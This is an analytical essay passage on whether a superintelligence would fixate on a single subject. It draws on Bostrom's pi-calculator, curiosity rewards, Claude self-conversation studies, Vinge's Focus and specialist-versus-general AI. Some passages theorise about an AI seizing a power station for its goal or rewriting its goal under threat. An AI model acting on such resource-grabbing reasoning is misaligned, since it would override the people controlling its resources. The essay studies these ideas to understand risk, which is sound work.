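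His point about design is more useful. He thought a mind that worked by balancing constraints would have no single line of code containing its goal. Today's language models are much closer to this than to a logical engine, and nobody can open one and replace its goal with calculating pi. At least with current methods, this weakens Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence that only calculates pi would be technically easier to build. Designers can still train a neural network on a very narrow reward, as AlphaZero's makers did with chess, but its abilities were just as narrow.

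The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted much of the orthogonality thesis. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 12*, he wrote that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". He objected to the idea that intelligent machines would try to take over the world, and blamed it on people projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He thought the urge to dominate comes from natural selection in one species of primate, and a machine with a different history need not have it.

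Bostrom's argument does not require an urge to dominate, because a pi calculator would take over a power station just to get electricity. Pinker's objection works better against the choice of goal. Designers could give a machine goals that need few resources or that concern only the next few hours, which would give it little reason to expand. The pi calculator seems dangerous partly because Bostrom chose a goal without any limit.

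### Could it think better of pi?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, a machine that escapes human control needs general intelligence, which covers every important mental ability, including moral reasoning. The orthogonality thesis, however, concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. They argued that a machine with general intelligence would be able to reflect on its goal, see that it was bad and change it. The mathematician Olle Häggström summarised their argument and replied to it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

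Häggström agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its goal but thought it would rarely change that goal. Suppose the pi calculator wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and until it changes its mind, its only standard is how many digits of pi it calculates. By that standard, it should almost always keep calculating.

Häggström argued that if the machine judged both goals by a deeper standard, that standard would have been its real final goal from the start. He admitted that this argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal such as calculating pi, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

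He also described a situation in which a machine would change its goal. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. It also promises to create and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser agrees. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its own goal.

Bostrom lists less dramatic reasons for an agent to change its goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trade with it, or delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part used more resources than it was likely to be worth. Such deletions could somewhat narrow the aims of a mind that had many, though probably not enough to leave it with only one.

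Morality could be another exception. If there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and if knowing them compels a mind to act on them, the pi calculator would give up pi unless calculating it were morally good. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström doubts that they all hold but thinks it would be unwise to rule that out.

Armstrong suggested to Häggström a way to compare these views. A mind's final goal may change, and some goals may be resting points, which no longer change once reached. If the orthogonality thesis is right, most goals are resting points. If the moral conditions all hold, there may be only one resting point. There could also be a handful, or none. A superintelligence would stay devoted to calculating pi only if that goal were a resting point, and nobody has observed a superintelligence that could settle whether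 it is.

### One goal or a hundred

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei criticised pessimists for assuming that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He cited research at his company, Anthropic, as evidence that models are far more psychologically complex. They acquire a wide range of humanlike motives from the human writing in their training data, and he believes later training mostly selects among these motives instead of creating a new goal. He still expected some undesirable behaviour in future models to be coherent and persistent, and considered that a serious risk.

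In a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Yudkowsky said that "monomaniacal" misdescribes the example. He wrote that the number of things a superintelligence wants "bears zero relevance to anything", because one that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would lead to the same results. According to him, writers discuss one that wants a single thing because it is simpler to explain.

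Yudkowsky is largely right about the danger. A machine with a hundred final goals is no safer than a pi calculator if human welfare is not among them. But the number of goals is crucial to the claim that a superintelligence would concentrate on a single subject. If Yudkowsky uses the machine with one goal only as a simplified model, he is not thereby predicting that a superintelligence would do so.

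The allocation example complicates this slightly, because a machine with a hundred goals might still spend nearly all its effort on one of them. It would then seem obsessed with a single goal to an observer, even though it had satisfied most of the others with little effort.

Mowshowitz accepts that current models are psychologically complex but expects this complexity to fade. He thinks it helps them cope with their limitations, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would no longer have those limitations and would act as an almost perfect optimiser. If he is right, models should become more consistent as they improve, which researchers can test.

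### Coherence in trained models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences in "Utility Engineering" (2025). They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then checked whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no such scale exists. Larger and more capable models contradicted themselves less often, and a single scale predicted their choices better. The researchers concluded that models' values become more coherent as the models grow.

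That fits Mowshowitz's expectation, but a coherent set of preferences can still be broad. A person who always ranks health above money and money above fame is consistent but still cares about several things. In the allocation example, both 2x + y and 2√x + √y are coherent, but only the first leads to a single subject. The study also relied heavily on hypothetical choices, which may differ from what a model does during a long task.

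In "The Hot Mess of AI" (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues divided models' errors into bias, which pushes answers in the same wrong direction every time, and variance, which scatters them. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has only bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has only variance, because its answers average 10, even though each one is still off by 4. Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

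Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less coherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to make more coherent errors on easy tasks, but not on the hardest ones. The researchers suggested that failures of future AI might look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is evidence against the view that current models secretly pursue a single goal, like the pi calculator. However, a system with a single goal can still make inconsistent errors, just as a chess player who only wants to win makes different blunders in different games. A system can also reduce its variance by averaging many attempts, which would turn a mixture of 6s and 14s in the example above into the correct answer. A superintelligence with plenty of computing power could do this for calculations, but not for actions it can take only once.

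Both studies used models far less capable than a superintelligence, and developers had trained them to help many people with many kinds of work. The results therefore cannot show whether a superintelligence would have one final goal or many, or whether one that started with the goal of calculating pi would keep that goal.

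## Horgan's guess about what a superintelligence would think about

The science journalist John Horgan wondered what a mind would think about if it could choose its own subject, unlike Bostrom's pi calculator, whose designers would choose for it. In Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, he guessed that a "cosmic computer" at the end of time would ponder the riddle of its own origin. He called the idea "admittedly drug-inspired" and spent only a couple of sentences on it.

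### Four guesses about a cosmic mind

Horgan began with films, in which intelligent machines usually want power, freedom or love. He reasoned that these goals are social and would become irrelevant if all the machines merged into one gigantic mind, which would then need something else to occupy its time.

Horgan compared his answer with three older ones. The novelist Olaf Stapledon thought that after millions or billions of years a cosmic mind would become an artist whose works were entire universes. The physicist Freeman Dyson guessed that it would be a scientist. Dyson admitted in a 1988 book that people cannot hope to know what such a mind would choose, but he told Horgan in 1993 that the search for knowledge would never end. Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961), about people who encounter a sentient planet, suggests that a superintelligence would be impossible to understand. Horgan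 added that ordinary human minds in the book are hard to understand too.

Dyson based his confidence partly on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. Mathematics can therefore go on for ever, and Dyson thought physics probably could too, because its laws are mathematical. That last step is weak, since physicists might one day know all the basic laws even if they couldn't prove some of the consequences. The theorem also shows only that there will always be more to learn, which is no reason to study one subject rather than another.

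Stapledon and Dyson each name an activity, which could cover any number of subjects. Lem names neither an activity nor a subject, and if he is right, nobody can. Only Horgan picks a single question, because he has "a hard time imagining" a godlike mind fussing over puzzles in mathematics or physics. His difficulty imagining this is poor evidence about such a mind. His argument from merging rules out social goals but leaves every other subject open.

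A superintelligence that studied only the riddle of its own origin might end up learning most of science. If it were built this century, it could look up much of that origin in its makers' files. But to explain how a universe came to contain its makers, it would have to study cosmology, evolution and the history of technology.

### Curiosity as a reward for progress

Theories of curiosity offer a way to test Horgan's guess, because they predict when an interest will last. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the AI researcher Schmidhuber (2008) proposed giving an agent one point of reward for each bit it saves by finding a shorter description of what it has observed.

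Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 flashes of a lamp that alternates between red and green. Storing each flash separately takes 1,000 bits. Once the agent notices the pattern, it can replace the record with a rule of perhaps 50 bits, which earns it a reward of 950 for the bits saved. After that, the agent can earn nothing more from the lamp. If the colours were random, the agent could never shorten the record and would earn nothing.

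Schmidhuber calls data more beautiful to an observer the fewer bits the observer needs to describe them, and he defines their interestingness as the rate at which their beauty increases. An agent gets bored if it always sits in the dark, where it can already predict everything, or if it watches white noise, which it can never predict. It also loses interest in a subject when progress there would take more effort than progress elsewhere. The digits of pi would soon bore it, since a short program generates all of them.

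The table shows how an agent divides its time between studying its own origin and studying botany. The first month on its origin saves 100 units, and each further month on that subject saves a fifth less than the one before. The first month on botany saves 60 units, and each further month saves a tenth less than the one before. The agent spends each month on whichever subject would save more.

| Month | Gain available from its origin | Gain available from botany | Choice |
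|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | Origin |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | Origin |
| 3 | 64 | 60 | Origin |
| 4 | 51 | 60 | Botany |
| 5 | 51 | 54 | Botany |
| 6 | 51 | 49 | Origin |
| 7 | 41 | 49 | Botany |
| 8 | 41 | 44 | Botany |
| 9 | 41 | 39 | Origin |

For three months the agent seems to study only its origin. It then begins to alternate between that and botany, and in the long run it spends about twice as long on botany, which was less rewarding at first but takes longer to exhaust.

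Horgan ended by asking whether the cosmic mind would solve the mystery or be stumped forever. On this theory, it would lose interest either way, because it would stop making progress. Its interest would last only if it kept getting closer to an answer without reaching it, and did so faster than it could learn about anything else.

The agent could still study one subject indefinitely. If work on its origin kept saving 64 units every month, it would never turn to botany. Expertise might keep it on one subject if each month of study made the next more productive. Even if mathematics is endless, as Dyson argued, the agent would stay with it only if discoveries kept coming quickly, because an infinite subject can still yield less and less.

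The theory does give an agent some reason to think about itself. The agent is involved in everything it does and observes, so Schmidhuber expects it to save bits by forming an internal symbol for itself. But this symbol is one part of a description of the whole world, and the agent would stop improving it once the same effort would save more bits elsewhere.

Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be curious in this sense. Schmidhuber proposed the drive mainly to help agents that have other goals but rarely receive rewards for them, and builders could leave it out. The orthogonality thesis implies that high intelligence does not guarantee curiosity. A machine without this drive would still investigate whatever helped it reach its goals.

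### The noisy TV

A different measure of curiosity can make an agent fixate. The simplest version rewards the agent for being surprised, and uses the size of its prediction error as the reward:

reward = (prediction − outcome)²

If a lamp is on (1) or off (0) according to a rule, the agent's error falls to zero as it learns the rule, and the agent moves on. If the lamp is random, the agent's best prediction is 0.5, so its reward stays at 0.25. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an imaginary television that shows random pictures, which a curious agent would keep watching.

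Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built the television in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had first trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, and the agents often learned to play well without seeing the score. Some avoided dying because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

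Burda and colleagues put agents in a maze of nine rooms, starting them in the room farthest from the goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. With curiosity added, they typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a TV and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when given enough time. The result confirms that random input can distract a curious agent. It does not show that the distraction is permanent, although these agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, which gave them a reason to leave the TV.

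Burda and colleagues point out that the same thing happens with something predictable if the agent learns badly, uses too simple a model or sees only part of what is going on. A machine could therefore stay with a subject because it could not understand it.

Researchers knew of the problem long before this experiment. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to Schmidhuber's work of 1991 and identifies his reward for progress as the first remedy. But progress was hard to measure, and Deepak Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to do it when they wrote *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). Their example was leaves moving in the wind, which an agent could watch for ever without learning anything it needed. They had the agent predict only those features of a scene that its own actions can affect.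 This excludes the leaves but not a TV with a remote control, so Burda's agents could still get distracted.

In another remedy, random network distillation, the agent learns to reproduce the output of a fixed, randomly generated network for each scene, instead of predicting what happens next. Its error is high only for scenes unlike those it has met before. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a limit to remedies that depend on novelty. An agent might ignore a TV that flips between a few preset pictures but still watch forever if the TV keeps showing new ones.

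*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared several rewards in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The agent could learn to predict what it would see in half of the cells, and a noisy TV elsewhere showed 200 random black or white pixels. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for prediction error had an average error of 7.1 on the learnable cells. The best possible error on pure noise is 7.07, so the agent had apparently learned almost nothing. Schmidhuber's reward for progress prevented fixation on the TV and brought the error down to 2.9, but an agent that wandered at random did better, at 2.3.

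A superintelligence that valued surprise for its own sake might know that its television was random and keep watching, just as one that calculates pi could know that its makers wanted something else. But developers have a strong incentive to correct this fault, because an agent that only watches a screen is useless to them. The noisy TV is also a poor model for Horgan's guess. An unanswerable question about the past produces no stream of surprising data, so even an agent that loved surprise would have little reason to dwell on it.

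### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Today's language models learn mainly by predicting text, and most have no built-in reward for curiosity. Researchers can still let a model write freely and see what it writes about. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described connecting two copies of the model with prompts such as "You have complete freedom." Anthropic analysed 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

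In 90 to 100 per cent of interactions, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most had moved on to cosmic unity, often using Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. One transcript contained a spiral emoji 2,725 times. Kyle Fish, who set up the experiment, recalled in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all of the conversations went this way.

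Anthropic named the end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that it had not trained the model to behave this way. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests, even though it had a task or a role to play in them.

The subject here is close to Horgan's, but two other results in the same document count against reading this as a mind that settles on one subject when left alone. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase. And when Anthropic let the model choose between pairs of tasks, it favoured easy and harmless ones but showed no consistent preference for any topic, whereas a mind devoted to consciousness should have chosen tasks about it.

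### Eighteen agents without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave single agents a memory they could write to and a way to message a human operator, who answered briefly. The prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Whenever the agent finished a response, the system started it again with its earlier messages and a note it had written to itself. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run, and sorted the 18 runs by what the agents did.

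| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent drew on what it knew about ant colonies to invent a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warning scents, then wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced through the code step by step and found four bugs. A Gemini agent incorrectly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. An Opus agent started with the ancient puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, and applied it to itself.

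In 11 of the 18 runs, the agent made itself the main subject. The prompt probably encouraged this, because it described the agent's cycles, memory and operator and gave it almost no other topic. The operator had some influence too. In a replication with 18 more runs of the same six models but without the messages, the experiments on the self disappeared, and runs of that kind moved to one of the other two categories. Szeider (2026), in a set of lecture slides called *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, still describes the behaviour as stable and specific to each model, which fits GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 better than Grok 4.

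A prompt's wording can easily push models towards this subject. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that simple prompts which kept a model's attention on its own processing reliably led GPT, Claude and Gemini models to claim they had experiences.

### How the pattern changed in 2026

Anthropic repeated the self-conversations for its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were about the conversation itself. Opus 4.6 most often discussed how far the exchange was a performance.

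The endings also changed. Claude Opus 4.1 reached spiritual bliss in 32 per cent of its conversations, and no model from the 4.5 generation onward did. Opus 4.6 usually ended up exchanging single emoji. In 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations, the two copies remained coherent but repeatedly discussed being unable to stop.

The drop in talk about consciousness partly reflects how the conversations were labeled. Mythos Preview's most common topic, in half of its conversations, was uncertainty, especially about its own experience. A reader could reasonably count many of those conversations as being about consciousness.

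Models from other companies can reach a similar state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) let six models, only one of them a Claude model, talk to themselves for 60 messages, and several converged on spiritual bliss. The researchers may have defined bliss differently from Anthropic, but the state does not seem to be unique to Claude.

### Training text, character and echo

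Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for his results. People have written many stories and essays in which a machine gains its freedom and wonders what it is, and a model that continues such a text will write about the same question. This explains the choice of subject, but not why GPT-5 and o3 always started projects while Opus 4.1 always philosophised, since their makers probably trained them on broadly similar text.

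Those differences seem to come from the later stages of training, in which a company gives its model a character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) discusses the idea that without a human partner, the character drifts towards whatever its training reinforced most. The researchers had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Whatever the topic, the copies ended up writing in a style characteristic of their model, even when they had no side to defend. Claude Haiku tended to comment on the conversation itself, as Anthropic found for Haiku 4.5. But the researchers had assigned the topics, so these end states were habits of speech and not interests.

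Two copies may also reinforce each other. Ko and Geiping credit Scott Alexander with suggesting that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. If the warmth grew by 10 per cent each turn, it would double in about seven turns and grow seventeenfold in thirty. That would fit the finding that conversations which ended after about seven turns rarely reached bliss. Reinforcement between copies cannot be the whole cause, because Szeider's Opus agents had no partner and still philosophised every time. But they received their own notes at the start of each cycle, which could have had a similar, weaker effect.

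The three explanations are compatible. Human writing could supply the subject, character training could make a model more or less likely to raise it, and repetition could turn a mild tendency into an obsession. No experiment has yet separated their effects. One way would be to change the character training while keeping the human writing and the conversation the same.

All three are about how people made these models and set up the tests, which is one reason the results are weak evidence about a superintelligence. A machine with different training could have different habits. Szeider's agents also had only ten cycles and could not run a program or look anything up, so for most of them reflection was the easiest thing to do. A superintelligence with laboratories and years to work would have far more choices.

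Horgan imagined a mind working on a mystery, but the models were not really investigating their favourite subject. Anthropic noted that pairs of models sometimes invented a small task together but dropped it within a few turns, and that they lacked direction when nobody gave them an objective. By Schmidhuber's standard, two copies exchanging emoji should be bored, because they have stopped making progress.

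The comparison between generations comes closest to showing how a model's interests change as it becomes more capable. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and Mythos Preview, capability rose greatly and the favourite topic changed, but the models did not concentrate more on any one subject. Anthropic also changed its training methods over that period, so even this small trend may have nothing to do with intelligence.

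## Vinge's Focus and systems built for one field

In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), rulers assign some of their people a subject and take away their interest in everything else. Vinge calls this condition Focus. It resembles the "onesidedness" he had imagined in humanlike machines six years earlier. The people in the novel are not superintelligent, and true artificial intelligence is one of their civilisation's "Failed Dreams", so the book is a thought experiment and gives no evidence about what a superintelligence would do. It does raise the practical question of how much a machine built for one field can achieve without a generalist to direct it.

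### How Focus works

In Vinge's novel, a civilisation called the Emergents infects people with a virus that settles in the brain. Technicians then use a device like an MRI scanner to make the virus release chemicals in particular places, until the person cares only about one speciality. Walton (2011), in *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, mentions Focused pilots, translators and a park designer, who are all slaves.

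Readers began debating Focus online soon after the book came out. In *Vinge's Focus Virus*, Muir (1999) thought an ordinary chess player with Focus could soon challenge a world champion. Tony Zbaraschuk, another reader, replied that Focus removes distractions, which lets people reach the limits of their ability but not exceed them. Muir mostly agreed, but said that in some jobs attention is the ability that counts. For example, a Focused guard could watch a bank of screens for 16 hours a day, every day for a year.

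Focused people can barely feed themselves, and Muir wrote that a Focused mother would let her child starve while she worked on her program. Reversing Focus can damage a person's memory or personality, or kill them.

Focus narrows a person's attention to the work and leaves out what they need to keep doing it. A Focused mathematician might therefore starve at the desk, whereas Bostrom's pi calculator would protect its power supply. This narrow attention makes the Focused easy to enslave, but it also means someone else has to look after them.

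### What the Focused would miss

Zbaraschuk argued that a Focused researcher could easily follow a wrong line of research. New ideas often come from mixing fields, and he doubted that a society would have many new ideas if its brightest people each thought about only one field. His example from the novel is the Emergents' Focused translators, who study an alien species, the Spiders, while a few Spiders secretly use them against the Emergents. Zbaraschuk thought that people who considered what the messages implied, instead of obsessing over the translation, might have noticed the plot. Muir was less sure, since nobody was looking for a plot and he had missed it himself as a reader.

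Muir suggested assigning the Focused good causes, such as feeding the poor of Calcutta. Matthew Hunter answered that a Focused person might plan such an effort but could not gather the resources for it, which is the hard part. Mary Kuhner worried more that the plan might begin with overthrowing the Indian government. She added that someone obsessed with an HIV vaccine might infect people to test it. Muir replied that a supervisor, or a second person Focused on ethics, could reject the bad plans and ask for others. Another reader pointed out that the person Focused on ethics might be wrong and impossible to stop.

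Every remedy in the thread except the ethics specialist relies on somebody with broad judgement. But Focus is a fictional disease, and Vinge decided what it could do and arranged the Emergents' defeat, so their defeat does not show that generalists beat specialists. The objections are more useful as a list of things to check in a real system.

| Problem with Focus | Would a specialised AI system have it? |
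|---|---|
| Specialists follow a wrong track | Yes, where no test reveals the mistake |
| They miss ideas from other fields | Only if their makers train them narrowly |
| Someone else must choose their goals | Usually |
| They neglect food and hygiene | No, because the owners supply power and repairs |
| The change may be permanent | No, because the owners can keep an earlier copy |

Muir also expected any business or country that used Focus to outcompete the rest. Walton writes that many readers said they would use Focus if it were voluntary and reversible, but that competition might then lead employers to hire only people who "volunteered". Makers of AI specialists do not have to damage a person to create one.

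### Why companies might build specialists

In 1993, Vinge disputed Eric Drexler's hopes of confining superhuman machines. Drexler later forecast a world of specialised systems, which he called comprehensive AI services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, explains that each service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, takes in a document, uses a limited amount of computing power, returns a translation and stops. It has no ongoing goal that would give it a reason to acquire more computers.

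Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, presents a collection of AI services that is general as a whole, although the individual services need not be. He describes research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". Once AI systems can do those tasks, they can develop a new service whenever someone needs one, which he counts as general intelligence. Automating research and development would also let AI systems improve AI technology without any single agent rewriting its own program.

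Drexler distinguished narrow tasks from narrow knowledge. A system that only translates does better if it also knows about medicine and law. This answers part of the objection about missed ideas, but somebody must still decide which services to request, and some owners may not want that job. A company might find it more convenient to tell one agent to run a business with little supervision than to use Drexler's bounded services.

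Cost also favours specialised models for common tasks. Suppose an existing general model costs 1.1 cents per use, and a specialised one would cost 0.1 cents per use after $1 million of development. The specialised model would save a cent per use, so it would pay for itself after 100 million uses. It would be worth building for a company that translates billions of messages, but not for one that translates a few thousand contracts.

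A third reason is that some fields make learning easier. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviews research on human experts. Weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts perform badly. People in the first group face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst may never find out.

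Machines can use the same advantage on a much larger scale. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can check every step. An AI system can therefore attempt millions of problems and learn from the results without waiting for a person to mark its answers. Tests do a similar job for code, though a program can pass its tests and still contain mistakes.

*A prediction on AI and mathematics* uses this reasoning to forecast that superhuman AI mathematicians will be followed shortly by superhuman machine-learning scientists, and then by "superhuman everything". It says it would be quite surprising if the mathematicians took more than ten years to arrive, and allows that AI research will still need some experiments. The forecast depends on mathematical skill carrying over to other work, in which case the specialist is only a stage on the way to a general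 system.

### Why one general system might do better

People specialise mainly because learning takes years. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economics writer Noah Smith notes that a person can master one or two complex subjects, while an AI system can be an expert in all of them. One of his readers gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Gerhard Frey noticed that a counterexample would produce an elliptic curve with apparently impossible properties, and Andrew Wiles built his proof on that link between distant parts of mathematics. Few mathematicians know enough about distant fields to notice such links, but a broadly trained model may be able to find them.

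A general model also spreads its development cost over many uses. If each specialist system costs $1 million to develop, a thousand of them cost $1 billion, and a company would have to maintain them all.

Mathematics contests allow a rough comparison of specialized and general systems. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was equivalent to a silver medal, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general Gemini model scored 35, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. The general model did better even though mathematics suits specialized systems unusually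 well, but this is not a clean test because the problems were different and DeepMind had given the model extra mathematical training.

Chess is evidence for specialization, since general language models in 2025 still played far worse than dedicated programs. A general model can make up for this by running a chess program. This would resemble the Emergents' arrangement, in which a generalist directs specialists, except that both would be machines.

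### Kelly and Chollet on general intelligence

The comparison between specialists and generalists assumes that a mind can be generally intelligent. Kevin Kelly disputes this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because thinking has many dimensions. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody considers squirrels smarter than people. Kelly also argues that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each task. Similarly, he says, machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them. He therefore expects many kinds of new minds, some specialised in one kind of thinking, instead of one mind far above the rest.

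Kelly is right that a single scale can mislead, but some comparisons don't need one. If a machine scored 90 on each of twenty kinds of thinking and the best person scored 70 on each, the machine would be ahead no matter which kinds mattered most. His argument about trade-offs also works best when the systems are the same size. A much larger general system can beat a small specialist, and learning one field sometimes helps with another.

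*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects the single scale but draws a more careful conclusion. A system that fails at something obvious may still have outstanding general intelligence, and one that excels on an IQ test may have little ability outside such tests. The paper notes that forecasts of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume that all minds can be ranked on a single scale.

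The AI researcher François Chollet went further in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes his claim that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Chollet thinks a brain is one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture, and that the environment now limits human intelligence more than the brain does.

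A reader's summary, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, traces part of this to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose one forecaster always predicts the same weather as yesterday and another always predicts a change. Averaged over all possible sequences of wet and dry days, they are right equally often. But real weather tends to persist, so the first forecaster does better.

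Yudkowsky gave roughly this answer to the theorem in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that the world has regularities, and a mind that learns them can do well at many tasks. He compared people with octopuses, which are also adapted to a particular life, but people solve a much more general problem and have walked on the Moon. He was testing Chollet's arguments and did not claim to have proved that an explosion would happen.

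Mind Matters (2018) quotes another of Chollet's arguments, that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than itself. This is weak evidence that it can't be done, since billions of people had also lived by 1900 without flying an aeroplane. Chollet's argument that individuals achieve little without the knowledge and tools of a civilisation is stronger. It is a good objection to a story about one isolated machine, but it has less force against a company that trains its systems on much of what people have written and runs thousands of copies of them.

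### What test scores show

The psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he called the shared factor *g*. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) stresses that general intelligence in this sense means correlation between abilities, regardless of how many there are. He treats 39 AI models from 2019 to 2025 as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

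Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one number per model predicts scores on 39 benchmarks very well. Epoch jokingly named the second pattern it found after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that fit this pattern are strong at long tasks with tools but relatively weak in mathematics and vision. In another analysis, Epoch compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders.

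These figures partly reflect the passage of time, so they are weaker evidence for a general ability than they appear. If five new models all outrank five old ones on two tests, the rank correlation across all ten is 0.76 even when the two rankings are unrelated within each group. Epoch AI gives the same warning, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Earlier studies also disagreed about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found a single general factor with another from the same year that found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

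Even a strong general factor could have either of two causes. Learning mathematics might make a model better at law, or companies might train each new model on more of both. In the second case, a company that trained a model only on mathematics could get a model that was good at mathematics but had no skill in law. The scores come from systems that companies have tried to make good at everything, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if a company tried to build a specialist.

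Individual results show how uneven AI ability can be. Smith reported that by early 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős marked as solved. The tools mostly found existing solutions in the literature, but in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. Smith also quotes an account of Google DeepMind's Aletheia system, which solved open mathematical problems on its own, including four of Erdős's.

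Other computer work was harder for AI that year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a test in which models rebuild real programs from scratch, sometimes working for weeks. The best score in July was 56 per cent. In another test, models played a complex board game repeatedly, and Epoch saw little evidence that they learned from experience.

These results come from different models and months, so the comparison is rough. They fit the view that AI advances fastest where computers can check the answers, though code is fairly easy to check too. The leading general models have become better at mathematics while keeping their other skills, so the results are not evidence that systems narrow as they improve.

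### Whether skill at AI research would be enough

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on only one of his ultraintelligent machine's abilities, its skill at designing machines. A system that surpassed people only at AI research would not be a superintelligence, but if its successors kept making large enough gains, they would produce an explosion within a single subject.

AI research is an unusually broad subject. It draws on mathematics, programming and engineering, and to make a successor better at medicine, a researcher has to be able to measure medical skill, but doesn't need to have it. Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten the world chess champion themselves, but they could tell from the results of its games whether the program was improving. An AI specialised in AI research could build abilities it lacked in the same way, as long as clear tests existed for them.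 For work without such tests, such as judging a political plan, it would need advice from something with broader judgement.

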